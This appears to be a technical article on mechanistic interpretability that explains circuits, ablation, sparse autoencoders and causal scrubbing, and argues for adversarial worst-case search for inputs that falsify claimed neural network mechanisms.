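# Adversarial search for inputs that falsify a claimed neural network mechanism

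## Circuits, features and the usual way of checking them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. They typically identify a few components and describe what those components do together, or identify a pattern of internal activity and describe what it responds to. Such an explanation implies a prediction about every input it covers, so a single input on which the network does something else can count against it. Adversarial search means looking for such inputs deliberately instead of relying on a sample to contain them.

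The accuracy of these explanations now matters for safety in practice. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for reading a model's internal activity now feed into monitors that the AI company Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use for experiments, splits the year 1732 into "17" and "32". The model turns each token into a vector (768 numbers in GPT-2 small), which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes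 the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer reads from it and adds its result back in.

Two kinds of component do the reading and adding. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position $i$, a head computes a set of weights $A_{ij}$ over position $i$ and the positions before it, and then adds

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

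to the stream, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are matrices that the model learned in training. The weights settle where the head looks, and the matrices settle what it copies from there. The other kind of component, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time and passes the vector through a bank of simple non-linear units called neurons. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered from 0 to 11, each with 12 heads and one MLP. That makes 144 heads and 12 MLPs in all. After the last layer the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

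Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the final stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. An experimenter can therefore replace one component's output with something else and run the rest of the model.

### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one task. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next token is "Mary". In the claimed mechanism, one group of attention heads detects that "John" has occurred twice, and a second group uses that signal to steer a third group, the name mover heads, away from "John". The name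 movers then copy the remaining name. The circuit has 26 heads, including some that play supporting roles and some that push against the right answer.

To check whether a circuit does the task, experimenters keep the whole model, ablate everything outside the circuit, and see whether the model still does the task. They can't run the circuit by itself because its components also need input from the rest of the network. Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative. Three kinds of replacement are common, and they give different results.

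Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant, which makes zero an unusual input.

Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set determines which information the circuit receives without computing it. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammatical template but three unrelated names. If they had averaged over ordinary IOI prompts, the mean would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which is part of what the circuit is supposed to work out.

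Resample ablation replaces a component's output with the output it gave on one other input, the corrupted input. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to connections as well as components. Where the circuit leaves out the connection from component X to component Y, the method subtracts X's ordinary contribution from Y's input and adds X's contribution from the corrupted run. X can thus send its real output to some later components and a corrupted output to others. An advantage of resample ablation is that the model really produces every substituted value. However, the circuit's output then depends on both the clean and the corrupted input, so a circuit can do well on a prompt with one corrupted input and badly on the same prompt with another.

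Faithfulness usually means how closely the circuit, run this way, reproduces the full model. Wang and colleagues measured it through the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the full model's logit difference averages 3.56, and it scores the right name higher 99.3% of the time. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small on IOI; the gap probably comes from different prompts or scoring.) The circuit's average differs from the model's by 0.46, so Wang and colleagues credit it with 87% of the model's performance.

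That figure compares two averages, so errors in opposite directions cancel. A circuit that overshot the model's logit difference by 3 on half the prompts and undershot it by 3 on the other half would score as perfectly faithful. Wang and colleagues themselves pointed out a second weakness. They built a smaller, naive version of their circuit that left out several groups of heads, and its average came within 0.1 of the model's, closer than the full circuit's. But the missing heads matter. When they knocked out all the name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads, which were among those missing from the naive circuit, took over.

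They therefore added a completeness test, which removes the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still agree. For their full circuit, removing random sets of heads or whole functional groups produced only small gaps between the two. A greedy search, which added one head at a time to the set to make the gap as large as possible, found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The search was over heads to remove, not inputs, but it is an early case of a circuit passing a test on random samples and failing the same test under optimisation.

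### Two more circuits

The greater-than task also recurs in this literature alongside IOI. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. On their account, seven attention heads carry the start year to the end of the prompt, and the MLPs in the last four layers then raise the probability of later years. For the corrupted input, they changed the last two digits of the start year to "01", which makes almost every end year acceptable and so removes the information the task needs.

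The score was the total probability on valid years minus the total on invalid ones. The full model scored 81.7% and the circuit 72.7%. In the opposite experiment, the circuit received the corrupted input and the rest of the model received the clean input, and the score dropped to −36.6%. So the circuit is nearly sufficient for the task, and the rest of the model cannot do the task without it.

The third task is completing a docstring, the block of text in a Python function that describes its arguments. The model is a small transformer with four layers and no MLPs. One prompt that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used begins with the line `def default(self, node, user, current, text, port, item)`, describes `current` and `text`, and breaks off where the next argument's name, `port`, should come. In the claimed mechanism, heads in the earlier layers copy the name of the last argument described,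 `text`, to the end of the prompt and to the position of the next argument in the definition line. Two heads in the final layer match these two copies and output the argument they find in the definition line. This is the weakest of the three accounts even on its own average-case test. With all other heads resample-ablated, the eight heads of the basic circuit choose the right argument on 42% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model and 17% for guessing.

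### Measuring disagreement on one input

Logit differences and probability differences look only at the tokens the experimenter had in mind. A circuit could rank "Mary" above "John" and still put most of its probability on "them", and the logit difference would not register it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary. If the model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the circuit gives it $Q(t)$, then

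$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9 and "John" 0.1. A circuit that gives them 0.6 and 0.4 has a divergence of $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.4)$, which is 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23. A circuit that swaps the model's probabilities, giving 0.1 and 0.9, has a divergence of about 1.76.

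The order of the two distributions matters. With the model first, as here, the divergence is especially large when the circuit assigns almost no probability to a token that the model rates as likely. When the model assigns nearly all its probability to one token, the divergence is roughly $-\ln Q$ for that token. A divergence of 0.05 then means that the circuit gives the token a probability of about 95%, and a divergence of 8 means about one in 3,000.

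### Sparse autoencoders and feature labels

In circuits made of heads and MLPs, a single component often does several unrelated things, so many researchers look for smaller units called features. The standard tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the idea to decades of work on sparse coding and dates its use on models with billions of parameters to mid-2024.

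An SAE takes an activation vector $x$, for instance the residual stream at one position, and encodes it as a much longer list of feature activations $f$. It then decodes the list into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. In the basic version, training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term favours accurate reconstruction, the second favours keeping most features off, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. A transcoder has the same design but reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so it approximates the MLP's computation rather than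 only reconstructing activations. Both are replacement networks, and researchers can score the faithfulness of either by replacing $x$ with $\hat{x}$, running the rest of the model, and measuring how much the output changes.

Training an SAE produces thousands of features without descriptions of what they mean, so researchers usually have a language model write the labels. They collect the passages on which a feature is most active, show these to the model with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description to use as the label. To score the label, they give a second model the label and a set of held-out passages, which were not used to write it. The second model predicts how active the feature will be on each token without seeing the activations, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In a variant that takes less compute, the model predicts only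 which passages activate the feature at all, and the score is based on the number of correct answers.

A good score shows that the label fits most of the text the scorer sampled, but it is much weaker evidence about unusual text. If a feature also responds to something that the label omits and that is rare in the held-out passages, the score barely changes. The score also doesn't test whether the feature's activation stays stable under small edits to the input, and SAE features are often unstable under such edits.

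### Adversarial examples and what averages hide

An adversarial example is an input chosen or altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The classic cases are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice, which an image classifier then assigns to the wrong category. Wang and colleagues used their proposed circuit to design adversarial examples for GPT-2 small. They reasoned that if the model finds the answer by detecting the duplicated name, duplicating the other name as well should cause errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

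The model answers these prompts incorrectly, but that is hardly evidence against the mechanism, which was used to devise them. Hanna and colleagues saw something similar when they reversed their prompt, giving the year the war ended and leaving the model to complete the year it started. GPT-2 small still favoured later years, using the same circuit. A counterexample to a claimed mechanism is an input that the mechanism covers but on which the model departs from the mechanism's prediction by more than a stated tolerance, whether or not the model's answer is correct.

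The tests researchers usually run are poorly suited to finding counterexamples because they report a mean. Suppose a circuit has a KL divergence of 0.05 on 990 inputs and 8 on another 10. Its mean divergence is about 0.13, the same as for a circuit with a divergence of 0.13 on every input, so a reader can't detect the 10 large failures from the mean. Held-out data does not help much, since it comes from the same source as the original sample and failures are just as rare in it. At this failure rate, a fresh sample of 100 inputs has about a 37% chance of containing no failures.

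A worst-case test scores the circuit by its largest divergence, or by a high percentile such as the 99.9th, and in this example both give 8. The gap between average and worst-case scores also appears in real measurements. In uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso's sample for the IOI circuit, the worst case was more than five standard deviations above the mean.

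## Stating a mechanism so that a single input can refute it

A published account of a mechanism is usually a diagram with a few paragraphs of explanation, and it rarely specifies which inputs would count against it. The IOI account covers prompts in which one name occurs twice and another once. It leaves open whether prompts with a third name are covered, and how closely the circuit's output must match the model's. If a critic finds a prompt on which the circuit fails, defenders of the account can always reply that the claim never covered that prompt.

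To make the claim testable, a researcher has to fix a scope $S$, a measure of disagreement $d$ and a tolerance $\tau$. Let $M(x)$ be the model's output on input $x$, and $H(x)$ the output that the mechanism predicts. The claim is then

$$d(M(x), H(x)) \le \tau \quad \text{for every } x \in S,$$

and one input in $S$ with a larger disagreement refutes it. The words "for every" matter here. If the claim is only that the average disagreement is small, or that the two agree on 99% of inputs, no single input can refute it and the tester has to estimate a rate instead.

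A tolerance of zero would refute nearly every circuit, since circuits leave out most of the model. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance. When the model is almost certain of the next token, a KL tolerance of 0.1 lets the circuit's probability for that token fall to about 90%, and a tolerance of 0.7 lets it fall to about half. The acceptable tolerance depends on what the explanation is for, but the researcher should choose it before seeing the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that when a claim misses a numerical threshold set in advance, it has failed in a specific way and its author can't quietly restate it in a weaker form.

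*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out a related problem. Circuit researchers often scan many candidates and refine them as results come in, which can make ordinary estimates from a fixed sample misleading. The paper proposes error estimates that stay valid under this repeated checking. Counterexamples are less vulnerable because anyone can rerun the model on the same input and see the same disagreement, however long the search took.

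### Four kinds of claim

The most common claim is that the circuit alone reproduces the model's output. Resample ablation also uses a corrupted input $x'$, so the claim predicts that $d(M(x), C(x, x')) \le \tau$ for every pair of $x$ and $x'$ in the scope, where $C(x, x')$ is the circuit's output. A counterexample is a prompt together with a corrupted input. A researcher can make a weaker claim by averaging over $x'$, but should say so.

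Other claims concern what the model ignores. The object that changes hands has no role in the IOI account, so replacing "a drink" with "a computer" should not affect the model's preference for "Mary" over "John". Two prompts that differ only in the object and give clearly different preferences would refute the claim. Preference should be measured as the logit difference between the two names, since the account doesn't cover other tokens. This test runs only the intact model, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of ablation. But a failure doesn't show which part of the account is wrong.

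A feature label, read strictly, means that the feature fires if and only if a concept is present. A single text can refute this by containing the concept without activating the feature, or by activating the feature without containing the concept. The tester needs an activation threshold that defines "fires" and a way to judge, independently of the feature, whether the concept is present.

Few neuron labels would hold up as if-and-only-if claims. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) scored labels for 512 neurons in an image classifier by dividing the area where the neuron is active and the concept is present by the area where at least one of these is true. A perfect label scores 1. The best single-concept labels averaged 0.059, and logical formulas of up to ten concepts averaged 0.099. One neuron whose best single label was "bullring" responds to sports fields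 in general. Such labels are useful approximations, but in most of the area where the neuron is active or the concept is present, only one of the two is true.

Finally, a researcher may claim that a replacement network matches the computation it replaces. For a transcoder, the claim has to specify whether disagreement is measured as the error in the MLP's output or as the resulting change in the model's final output. Later layers can be more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others, so a small error in the MLP's output can change the model's answer while a large one has no effect.

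### How wide to draw the scope

The scope determines how many inputs could refute the claim. The options below run from one sentence pattern to every possible string.

| Scope | Example for the IOI circuit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original template | The same sentence with other names, places and objects | Gives no evidence about other wordings |
| Paraphrases | "John and Mary were at the store when John handed a drink to" | Someone has to judge whether the task is still the same |
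| One-token edits | Any other token in place of "store" | Many edits break the sentence or change the right answer |
| Small numerical neighbourhood | The prompt's token vectors, with each number shifted slightly | Most points in it correspond to no text |
| Any string | Source code, or random tokens | The account must predict something even where there are no names |

One-token edits are a convenient scope for a search because there are finitely many of them. The standard IOI prompt has 14 tokens, so with a vocabulary of about 50,000 it has roughly 700,000 one-token edits. Numerical neighbourhoods suit images, because a small change to a pixel value gives another valid value, and they also suit mathematical proofs. Feature labels tend to have the widest scope by default, because a label such as "legal text" has no stated limit on where it applies.

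Even claiming that a mechanism holds across paraphrased prompts is demanding. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites earlier work in which an automated circuit-finding method returned markedly different circuits when researchers defined the same behaviour with paraphrased prompts. It also cites explanations that looked faithful on the data used to find them but failed to generalise.

The conclusion is less clear when a circuit holds on its template but fails on a paraphrase. If the claim was only about the template, it implies nothing about the paraphrase, so the failure does not refute it. A model may well use different parts for different wordings, and Barez and colleagues note that components outside a circuit may handle edge cases. Requiring an account of one task to cover all text would also rule out nearly all partial explanations, which are most of what researchers have for large models.

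The opposing argument is that many mechanisms agree on a narrow set of inputs, so success on the template can't show which of them the model has. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and must choose the doctor's gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is male and every male is a doctor, and that one neuron causes the masculine form. "Fires for doctors" and "fires for men" then fit the data equally well, but only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. Telling them apart requires a sentence from outside that data, about a female doctor or a man with another job.

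If the researcher fixed the scope of a claim beforehand, an input outside that scope does not refute it. But papers seldom limit their descriptions this way. A description of heads as detecting duplicated names predicts their behavior on any text with a duplicated name, so a failure outside the template refutes it. Evidence from one template also gives little assurance to someone who wants to build a monitor on the explanation, because the monitor will run on arbitrary text.

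### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) gives a general recipe for deriving predictions from a claimed mechanism. The hypothesis implies that certain activations can be swapped between inputs without changing the model's behaviour, and the experimenter makes those swaps.

To state the hypothesis, the researcher draws a small graph of human-readable variables and matches each variable to a part of the model. For example, the hypothesis about a toy model that reads three numbers might be that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D reports whether either check succeeded. The third number and part C are supposed to be irrelevant. This hypothesis permits two kinds of swap. When the model runs on (5, 6, 7), part A may take its output from a run on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both, and part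 C may take its output from a run on any input.

The algorithm makes as many of these swaps as it can at once:

1. It picks a reference input at random and starts from the model's output.
2. For each part that feeds into the output and appears in the hypothesis, it draws another input on which the matching variable has the same value.
3. For the parts that the hypothesis leaves out, it draws any input from the dataset.
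4. It repeats this one level further down, with the newly drawn inputs as references, until it reaches the model's own inputs.
5. The model computes an answer from this patchwork, and the experimenter scores it against the correct label for the original reference input.

Averaging over many repetitions gives the scrubbed loss. If the hypothesis is right, the scrubbed loss should equal the model's ordinary loss.

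Redwood Research tried this on a three-layer transformer with two heads per layer, which classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. On their account, heads 1.0 and 2.0 (head 0 in layers 1 and 2) check that the string has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 tracks the nesting depth from right to left, adding one for each closing parenthesis and subtracting one for each opening one, and checks that the depth never becomes negative. The string is balanced if it passes both checks.

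Suppose the reference input is `(()())`, which is balanced. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 may take their outputs from `())(()`, which has three parentheses of each kind and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 may take its output from `()))`, where the depth counted from the right never becomes negative. Everything else may run on `)))(`. The hypothesis implies that the model will still answer "balanced", even though none of the three substituted strings is balanced.

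Redwood Research scored each version of the hypothesis on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. An early version, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 only compared the counts of opening and closing parentheses, scored 88%. Adding the check on the first parenthesis raised the score to 93%. The two versions make different predictions for strings such as `)()(`, which have equal counts but start with a closing parenthesis. The heads do signal "unbalanced" on these strings, so the strings are counterexamples to the early version, though its 88% score did not reveal them.

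More detailed hypotheses scored lower. When the researchers also specified how the heads compute their checks, the score fell to 72%. The method sets no threshold for success, and one of its developers wrote a few months later that they didn't really know what such numbers meant. They would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%, but the scores they had were too low for that.

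### When errors cancel

An average loss can also give a perfect score to a false hypothesis. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer et al., 2023) shows this with small programs whose workings are known. In one example, the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last element is either 1 or −1. The program adds up the whole list and then mistakenly adds 2. The false hypothesis is that the program ignores the last element, so causal scrubbing may swap that element at random.

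| Swap of the last element | Share of runs | Loss before | Loss after | Change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 becomes −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 becomes 1 | 25% | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| No change | 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average | | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The swaps correct the program's mistake in a quarter of the runs and double it in another quarter, so the average loss stays the same. The program isn't just guessing, since random labels give a loss of 6. Comparing the outputs run by run shows that the hypothesis is false, because it implies that the output never changes, but the output changes by 2 in half the runs. The changes in loss can cancel like this only if the model makes mistakes, because a swap can't improve an answer that is already right.

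Scheurer and colleagues recommend checking the loss on individual samples. In the discussion under their post, a commenter suggested comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original model's, for instance by KL divergence. One of causal scrubbing's developers objected that researchers sometimes want to explain only average performance, and that a direct comparison would penalise an explanation for leaving out random interference. The commenter replied that a component with no net effect on one dataset might be crucial on another. The commenter's argument is stronger when a claim covers every input in a scope. A tolerance applied to each input can allow for small random effects without letting large errors cancel.

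The same developer saw that the tester could make the test harsher by choosing the swaps that make the hypothesis look worst, since every permitted set of swaps should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is true. Scheurer and colleagues agreed that scoring by the worst result would avoid their examples of cancellation, but they expected it to give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

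### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Another limitation of causal scrubbing, which worst-case scoring does not remove, is that it checks what a part of the model computes but not how. For positive numbers, a program that tests whether $1/x_0 < 1/x_1$ passes perfectly under the hypothesis that it tests whether $x_0 > x_1$, because the two tests always agree.

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose criteria that also compare intermediate steps. The researcher supplies one function, $\alpha$, that translates the model's activations into the variables of the claimed mechanism, and another, $\gamma$, that translates them back. Equivalence criteria require the translated activations to match the mechanism's own values. Replaceability criteria require the model's final answer to survive when the mechanism's values, translated back, take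 the place of real activations. The researcher checks both for each step separately and for all steps up to a given point, since small errors can build up. If $M_i(x)$ is the model's state after step $i$ and $H_i(x)$ is the mechanism's, cumulative equivalence requires

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\alpha_i(M_i(x)) = H_i(x)\right] \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

for inputs drawn from a distribution $D$.

They tested the criteria on a two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems with 99.76% accuracy. A 2-SAT problem asks whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies a formula such as $(x_0 \lor x_1) \land (x_1 \lor \neg x_2)$. The formulas had ten clauses and up to five variables, which allows 32 assignments. In the claimed mechanism, the first layer parses the text into clauses. In the second layer, 34 neurons evaluate the formula under various assignments, and the model answers "satisfiable"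 if any neuron is strongly active.

Palumbo and colleagues compared two readings of these neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron fires if the formula is true under any assignment on that neuron's list. The other uses decision trees, which also allow some assignments to suppress a neuron. The simpler reading mispredicted the neurons' states on up to 30.9% of formulas, compared with 18.2% for the decision trees. But when the values it predicted replaced the real activations, the model's answer changed on at most 0.29% of formulas, compared with 1.28% for the trees. A test of outputs alone would therefore have favoured the simpler reading, even though it describes the neurons less accurately.

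These are still average-case tests. The parsing step matched the model on every test formula, but the 95% confidence bound on its error rate was 0.0000374, so it could still fail on up to about one formula in 27,000. The results also depend on what counts as a match. When Palumbo and colleagues required the parser to preserve the order of the two terms in each clause, its error bound rose to 84.9%. They also tested a published account of a transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. One intermediate step always matched when they treated states with the same downstream effects as equal, but never matched when they rounded its values to one decimal place. The claim therefore has to specify what counts as a match, as well as the tolerance.

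### Stating what would count against a claim

Several papers from 2026 argue that researchers should state what would falsify their claims. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten interpretability papers and found none with a falsifiability test, although three had a partial sensitivity analysis. In a larger set of 30, none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details. Both samples were small, and Lin and Liu present them as support for an argument, not as an estimate for the whole field. Their verdict seems harsh on the IOI paper, one of the ten, because that paper included a completeness test that could fail and did fail under greedy search.

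Lin and Liu ask researchers who make causal claims to number their assumptions and to test each core assumption, analyse the effect of violating it, or name a finding that would count against it. For the IOI circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every pathway for the task and that patching activations does not switch on normally dormant parallel pathways. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims about minimal circuits that includes evidence of necessity, stability across random seeds and robustness on held-out data. The checklist has no item for deliberately searching for counterexamples, so a circuit could satisfy every item and still have them.

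*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows why a positive result needs a suitable control. The study tested whether a language model, when it explains an answer, reuses information about a misleading hint that had influenced the answer. In one model, editing the activations along a direction that encoded the hint had a much larger effect than editing them along a random direction with matched geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so most of it did not depend on which hint the model had seen.

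A single input can refute the claim "The circuit matches the model on every input in this set", because the claim is false if the two differ on any input in the set. "The model uses this information somewhere" could still be true after any number of failed tests, since the information might travel by a route that nobody tested. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed test as showing only that the claim is "not established". That verdict suits the second kind of claim, and it is consistent with letting one input refute the first.

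### Predicting the model's mistakes

A mechanism can also imply that the model will give a wrong answer on some input that nobody has tried. If the model makes that mistake, the result supports the mechanism, but if it answers correctly, the input is a counterexample.

In an early case, Mu and Andreas studied a model that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They found a neuron that responds to "nobody" in the second sentence and pushes the model towards "contradiction". The model correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows from a sentence about three women preparing a meal. When they changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, the model answered "contradiction", as they had predicted. Another neuron responds to words related to couches,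 and they used it to cause the same mistake by adding "near a couch" to a sentence about women sitting around a table.

They did the same with the image classifier. One neuron responds to water that isn't blue and contributes to the label "swimming hole". When they made the water in a picture blue, the label changed to "grotto". Another neuron responds to ice and igloos and contributes to the label "clean room". Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the label to "clean room".

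The igloo result is better evidence than the blue water result. Blue water caused the same mistake in several networks with other designs, which suggests a bias in their shared training data, so the mistake is weak evidence about one particular neuron. The igloo did not have this effect across the other networks, as one would expect if the cause was specific to the network Mu and Andreas examined. They chose their examples by hand and gave no overall success rate, so it is unclear how often such predictions fail. The IOI researchers' test with duplicated names was more informative in this respect, because they measured error rates over many prompts and included a control sentence of similar length.

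A false hypothesis can still lead to a correct prediction, as the cancellation example shows. Even so, one of causal scrubbing's developers came to prefer this kind of test to the method's percentages. They proposed using the scrubbing score to look for explanations, then judging those explanations by whether they help someone construct adversarial examples or tell apart the mechanisms a model might be using.

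## Methods of searching for the worst input

Once a researcher has fixed a scope, a measure of disagreement and a tolerance, testing the claim becomes an optimisation problem. For a circuit, the tester looks for the prompt $x$ and corrupted input $x'$ in the scope that make

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x) \,\|\, C(x, x')\big)$$

as large as possible. A pair above the tolerance refutes the claim. If the search finds none, the conclusion depends on the method, because the largest value a search finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum.

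If the set of inputs is small enough, the tester can try all of them. With one fixed corrupted input, the tester can run the circuit on all of the roughly 700,000 one-token edits of the standard IOI prompt. This takes fewer runs than the million that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso made for each circuit they tested, and it shows whether the claim holds for every input in the set. There are about 230 billion two-token edits of the same prompt, so for edits of two or more tokens the tester has to choose which inputs to try.

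### Random sampling

The simplest method is to draw prompts and corrupted inputs at random from the task's template, compute the divergence for each pair, and report the maximum and some high percentiles. It needs no gradients and works with any kind of ablation. Most of the computation is one circuit run per pair, since the tester can store the full model's output for each prompt and reuse it.

A percentile computed from a sample may fall below the true one by luck. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show how to choose a value from the sample that is probably at least as high as the true percentile. Let $q_p$ be the true $p$-th percentile of the divergence, with $p$ written as a fraction, and sort $n$ independent draws from smallest to largest. The $k$-th smallest value, $D_{(k)}$, is at least $q_p$ exactly when fewer than $k$ draws fall below $q_p$. Each draw falls below $q_p$ with probability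 $p$, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution, and

$$\Pr\left(D_{(k)} \ge q_p\right) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j}.$$

To leave a safety margin $\epsilon$, they take $k$ to be $(p + \epsilon)n$, rounded up.

Suppose a tester wants to bound the 99th percentile of the divergence using 1,049 independent draws and a margin of 0.005. Because $0.995 \times 1049 \approx 1{,}043.8$, the tester takes the 1,044th smallest value, which is the sixth largest. This value is below the true 99th percentile only if five or fewer draws land in the top 1% of the distribution. On average about 10.5 draws land there, and the probability of five or fewer is 5%. If the sixth-largest divergence is 4, the tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of all pairs have a divergence of 4 or less.

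Using the largest value in the sample as the bound would give the same confidence after only 299 draws, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 5%, but that bound is usually looser. Higher percentiles need more draws. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236. Computing the binomial sum exactly requires fewer draws than the standard shortcut formulas. For the 1,049-draw example, the Chernoff bound requires 1,937 draws and Hoeffding's inequality requires 59,915.

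The calculation assumes independent draws, but most of the data in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* are not independent. Its main experiments paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted inputs, so one odd prompt appears in 1,000 of the million pairs. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating the million pairs as 1,000 independent draws, which they consider an underestimate. The confidence for the 99th percentile is then 93.4%, with the same margin as before.

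The tester also has to fix $n$ in advance, because the guarantee no longer holds if they stop as soon as the percentile looks good. The error estimates in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* allow repeated checking, but they bound a mean rather than a maximum. If the tester scores each pair 1 when its error exceeds the tolerance and 0 otherwise, the mean is the failure rate, so the method bounds how often the circuit fails.

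With a graded score, the guarantee is much weaker. In one experiment, the score was the share of the IOI logit difference recovered by restoring a circuit's activations in a corrupted run, clipped to between 0 and 1. It took only 102 samples to certify a mean score of at least 0.90 for a 13-head circuit. If that circuit had failed completely on 1% of prompts, 102 random prompts would have included none of those failures 36% of the time. The paper defends clipping by arguing that extreme outliers can come from unnatural interventions. That is reasonable for a mean, but a worst-case test needs to examine those outliers.

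### Failures too rare to sample

If a circuit fails on one pair in a million, the chance that a million independent draws all miss the failure is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-1} \approx 0.37.$$

If $n$ random draws produce no failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Three million draws without a failure, for example, put the rate below about one in a million. This bound applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a change in the inputs a model receives can make a rare failure much more common.

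One remedy is to sample more heavily where failures seem likely, such as on prompts the model answers incorrectly. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and Zhang (2026) found that the IOI circuits they tested gave the same answer as GPT-2 small on at least 97.3% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on at most 41.7% of those it got wrong. The model errs on about 0.7% of IOI prompts, so a random sample of 1,000 contains only about seven errors. To collect 300 errors, the tester can run the model alone on about 43,000 prompts and then run the circuit only on the ones it got wrong.

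A sampler can also adjust as results come in. The adaptive version of *Certified Interventional Fidelity* steers the choice of intervention, for example which activations to swap and which input to take them from. At each step it draws from a mixture

$$q = (1 - \alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde{q},$$

where $\Pi$ is the original distribution and $\tilde{q}$ favours interventions that resemble past failures. It then multiplies each score by $\Pi/q$, so an intervention drawn five times as often as it should be counts for a fifth as much. The weighted average still estimates the mean under $\Pi$. This helps more with finding failures than with certifying their absence. On an image classifier, ordinary sampling certified one good simplified network after 64 samples, while the adaptive version needed 131.

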